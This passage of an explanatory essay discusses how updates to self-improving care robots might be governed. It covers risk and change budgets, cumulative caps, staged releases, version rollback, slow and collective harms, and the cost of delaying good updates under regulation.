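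R is the risk of the new version, ε is the highest acceptable risk, C is the cost of a change, and β is the total budget for one update. A verifier checks the constraints before the robot uses the new version. The paper also calls for logs of every change, a way to restore earlier versions, and human authorisation for high-risk changes. In safety-critical uses, a new goal, model structure or body would need a person's approval.

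Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system carries out the whole cycle they propose. The risk constraint would be the most useful if R could be measured, but measuring rare risks takes more trials than anyone can run on a robot that changes quickly. The budget is easier to enforce because it requires only a way to measure the size of a change, not a forecast of what the robot will be able to do.

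The size of an edit, however, is a poor guide to its danger. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the arm's code could send the arm the wrong way. Measuring how much the robot's movements change on a fixed set of test lifts would be better, although it would miss differences that appear only outside those tests.

Small changes can also add up. If each weekly update could raise the robot's grip force by 2%, the force could be 2.8 times as high after a year, even though every update stayed within its limit. A cap should therefore apply to the total change since the last version that an independent assessor examined, not to the change since the previous week. Once the robot reached the cap, it could not change further in that direction until someone examined it again.

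### Staged release and stored versions

Updates also need time between them so that problems can show up. Suppose a maker has 2,000 care robots, each performing 20 lifts a day, and about one lift in 20,000 injures a patient. An update adds a fault that causes one further injury in every 2,000 lifts. If all the robots get the update at once, the fault causes 20 injuries a day on top of the usual two or so.

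In a staged release, the maker might install the update on 20 robots for two weeks, then on 200 for another two weeks, and only then on the rest. The first 20 robots perform 5,600 lifts in their two weeks. Without the fault, there would be about a one-in-four chance that they cause an injury in that time. The fault would add about three injuries on average, and the maker would probably notice and withdraw the update. There is about a 6% chance that the fault causes no injuries in the first stage. If the update then went to 200 robots, the fault would cause about two injuries a day.

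A smaller fault would probably get through. If the update doubled the normal injury rate, the 200 robots in the second stage would cause five or six injuries instead of about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each release also takes four weeks, so the maker can complete only 13 a year if updates don't overlap. Running several updates at once would be faster, but then it would be hard to tell which one had caused an injury.

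When a release goes wrong, the maker needs an earlier version to return to. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety-software versions, but the maker cannot restore a version from a log. The maker has to store the policy, the control program, their settings and the robot's memory together, because an old policy may misinterpret data that a newer one saved. If the robots have new grippers, the old version may no longer work at all, so Feng and colleagues want to be able to restore both software and hardware. Restoring an earlier version does not undo injuries, and it helps only with the robots that the maker can reach.

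### Slow harm and harm from many machines

A two-week trial can't reveal harm that takes months to appear. Suppose patients used to push up with their legs during a transfer, and the robot learns that the lift goes more smoothly if it takes all their weight. No patient has an accident, but over the winter many lose leg strength, and some can no longer stand. A force limit wouldn't prevent this, a staged release would end too soon to detect it, and staff might attribute the decline to age.

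To detect such harm, the maker could leave a randomly chosen tenth of the robots on the old version for a year and compare patient outcomes. Patients lose little if the two versions are equally good. If the new one is clearly safer, some patients miss the benefit for the sake of the comparison, which requires their consent and an ethics committee's approval.

Robots that are safe separately can also cause harm together. Each robot in a care home might learn to wait in the corridor near its next patient, which saves a minute. One robot leaves the corridor clear, but eight would stop anyone from pushing a bed through during a fire. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess interactions between machines that they arrange to work as a whole. It is less clear who would assess robots from three manufacturers that share a corridor. Feng and colleagues propose "collective verification"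 for groups of robots but don't describe how it would work. The care home could set a rule about where robots may wait, but someone would first have to foresee the problem or learn of it from a near miss.

### The cost of waiting

The strongest practical objection to strict approval is that it delays good updates as well as bad ones. At one injury per 20,000 lifts, the 2,000 robots injure two patients a day. If a new version halves that rate, each day of delay leads to one avoidable injury. A six-month review would result in about 180 avoidable injuries, and a staged release over four weeks would result in about 26.

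The review might not catch a bad update either. No assessor could detect a doubled injury rate without data from tens of thousands of lifts. But a physiotherapist who watched the underarm lift once would probably see the danger to the shoulders. Expert review works best for new kinds of movement, where someone may recognise a known hazard, while staged release works better for small changes to familiar movements. This favours plans like the FDA's, which let routine changes through and send new kinds of change back for review.

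Some rules also discourage improvement. Under the Omnibus, if a company lawfully sells the first robot of a model before the high-risk rules start to apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them. A significant design change ends the exemption, even if it is meant to make the robot safer. A manufacturer that knows of a tolerable fault in its robot might therefore leave it unfixed.

Regulators could speed up approval of updates that only restrict what a robot does, such as Waymo's update that kept its cars out of bad weather. Such updates are usually safer, but they still need some testing. If the care robot stops lifting patients above a certain weight, a nurse may have to lift those patients by hand, and may hurt her back or drop them.
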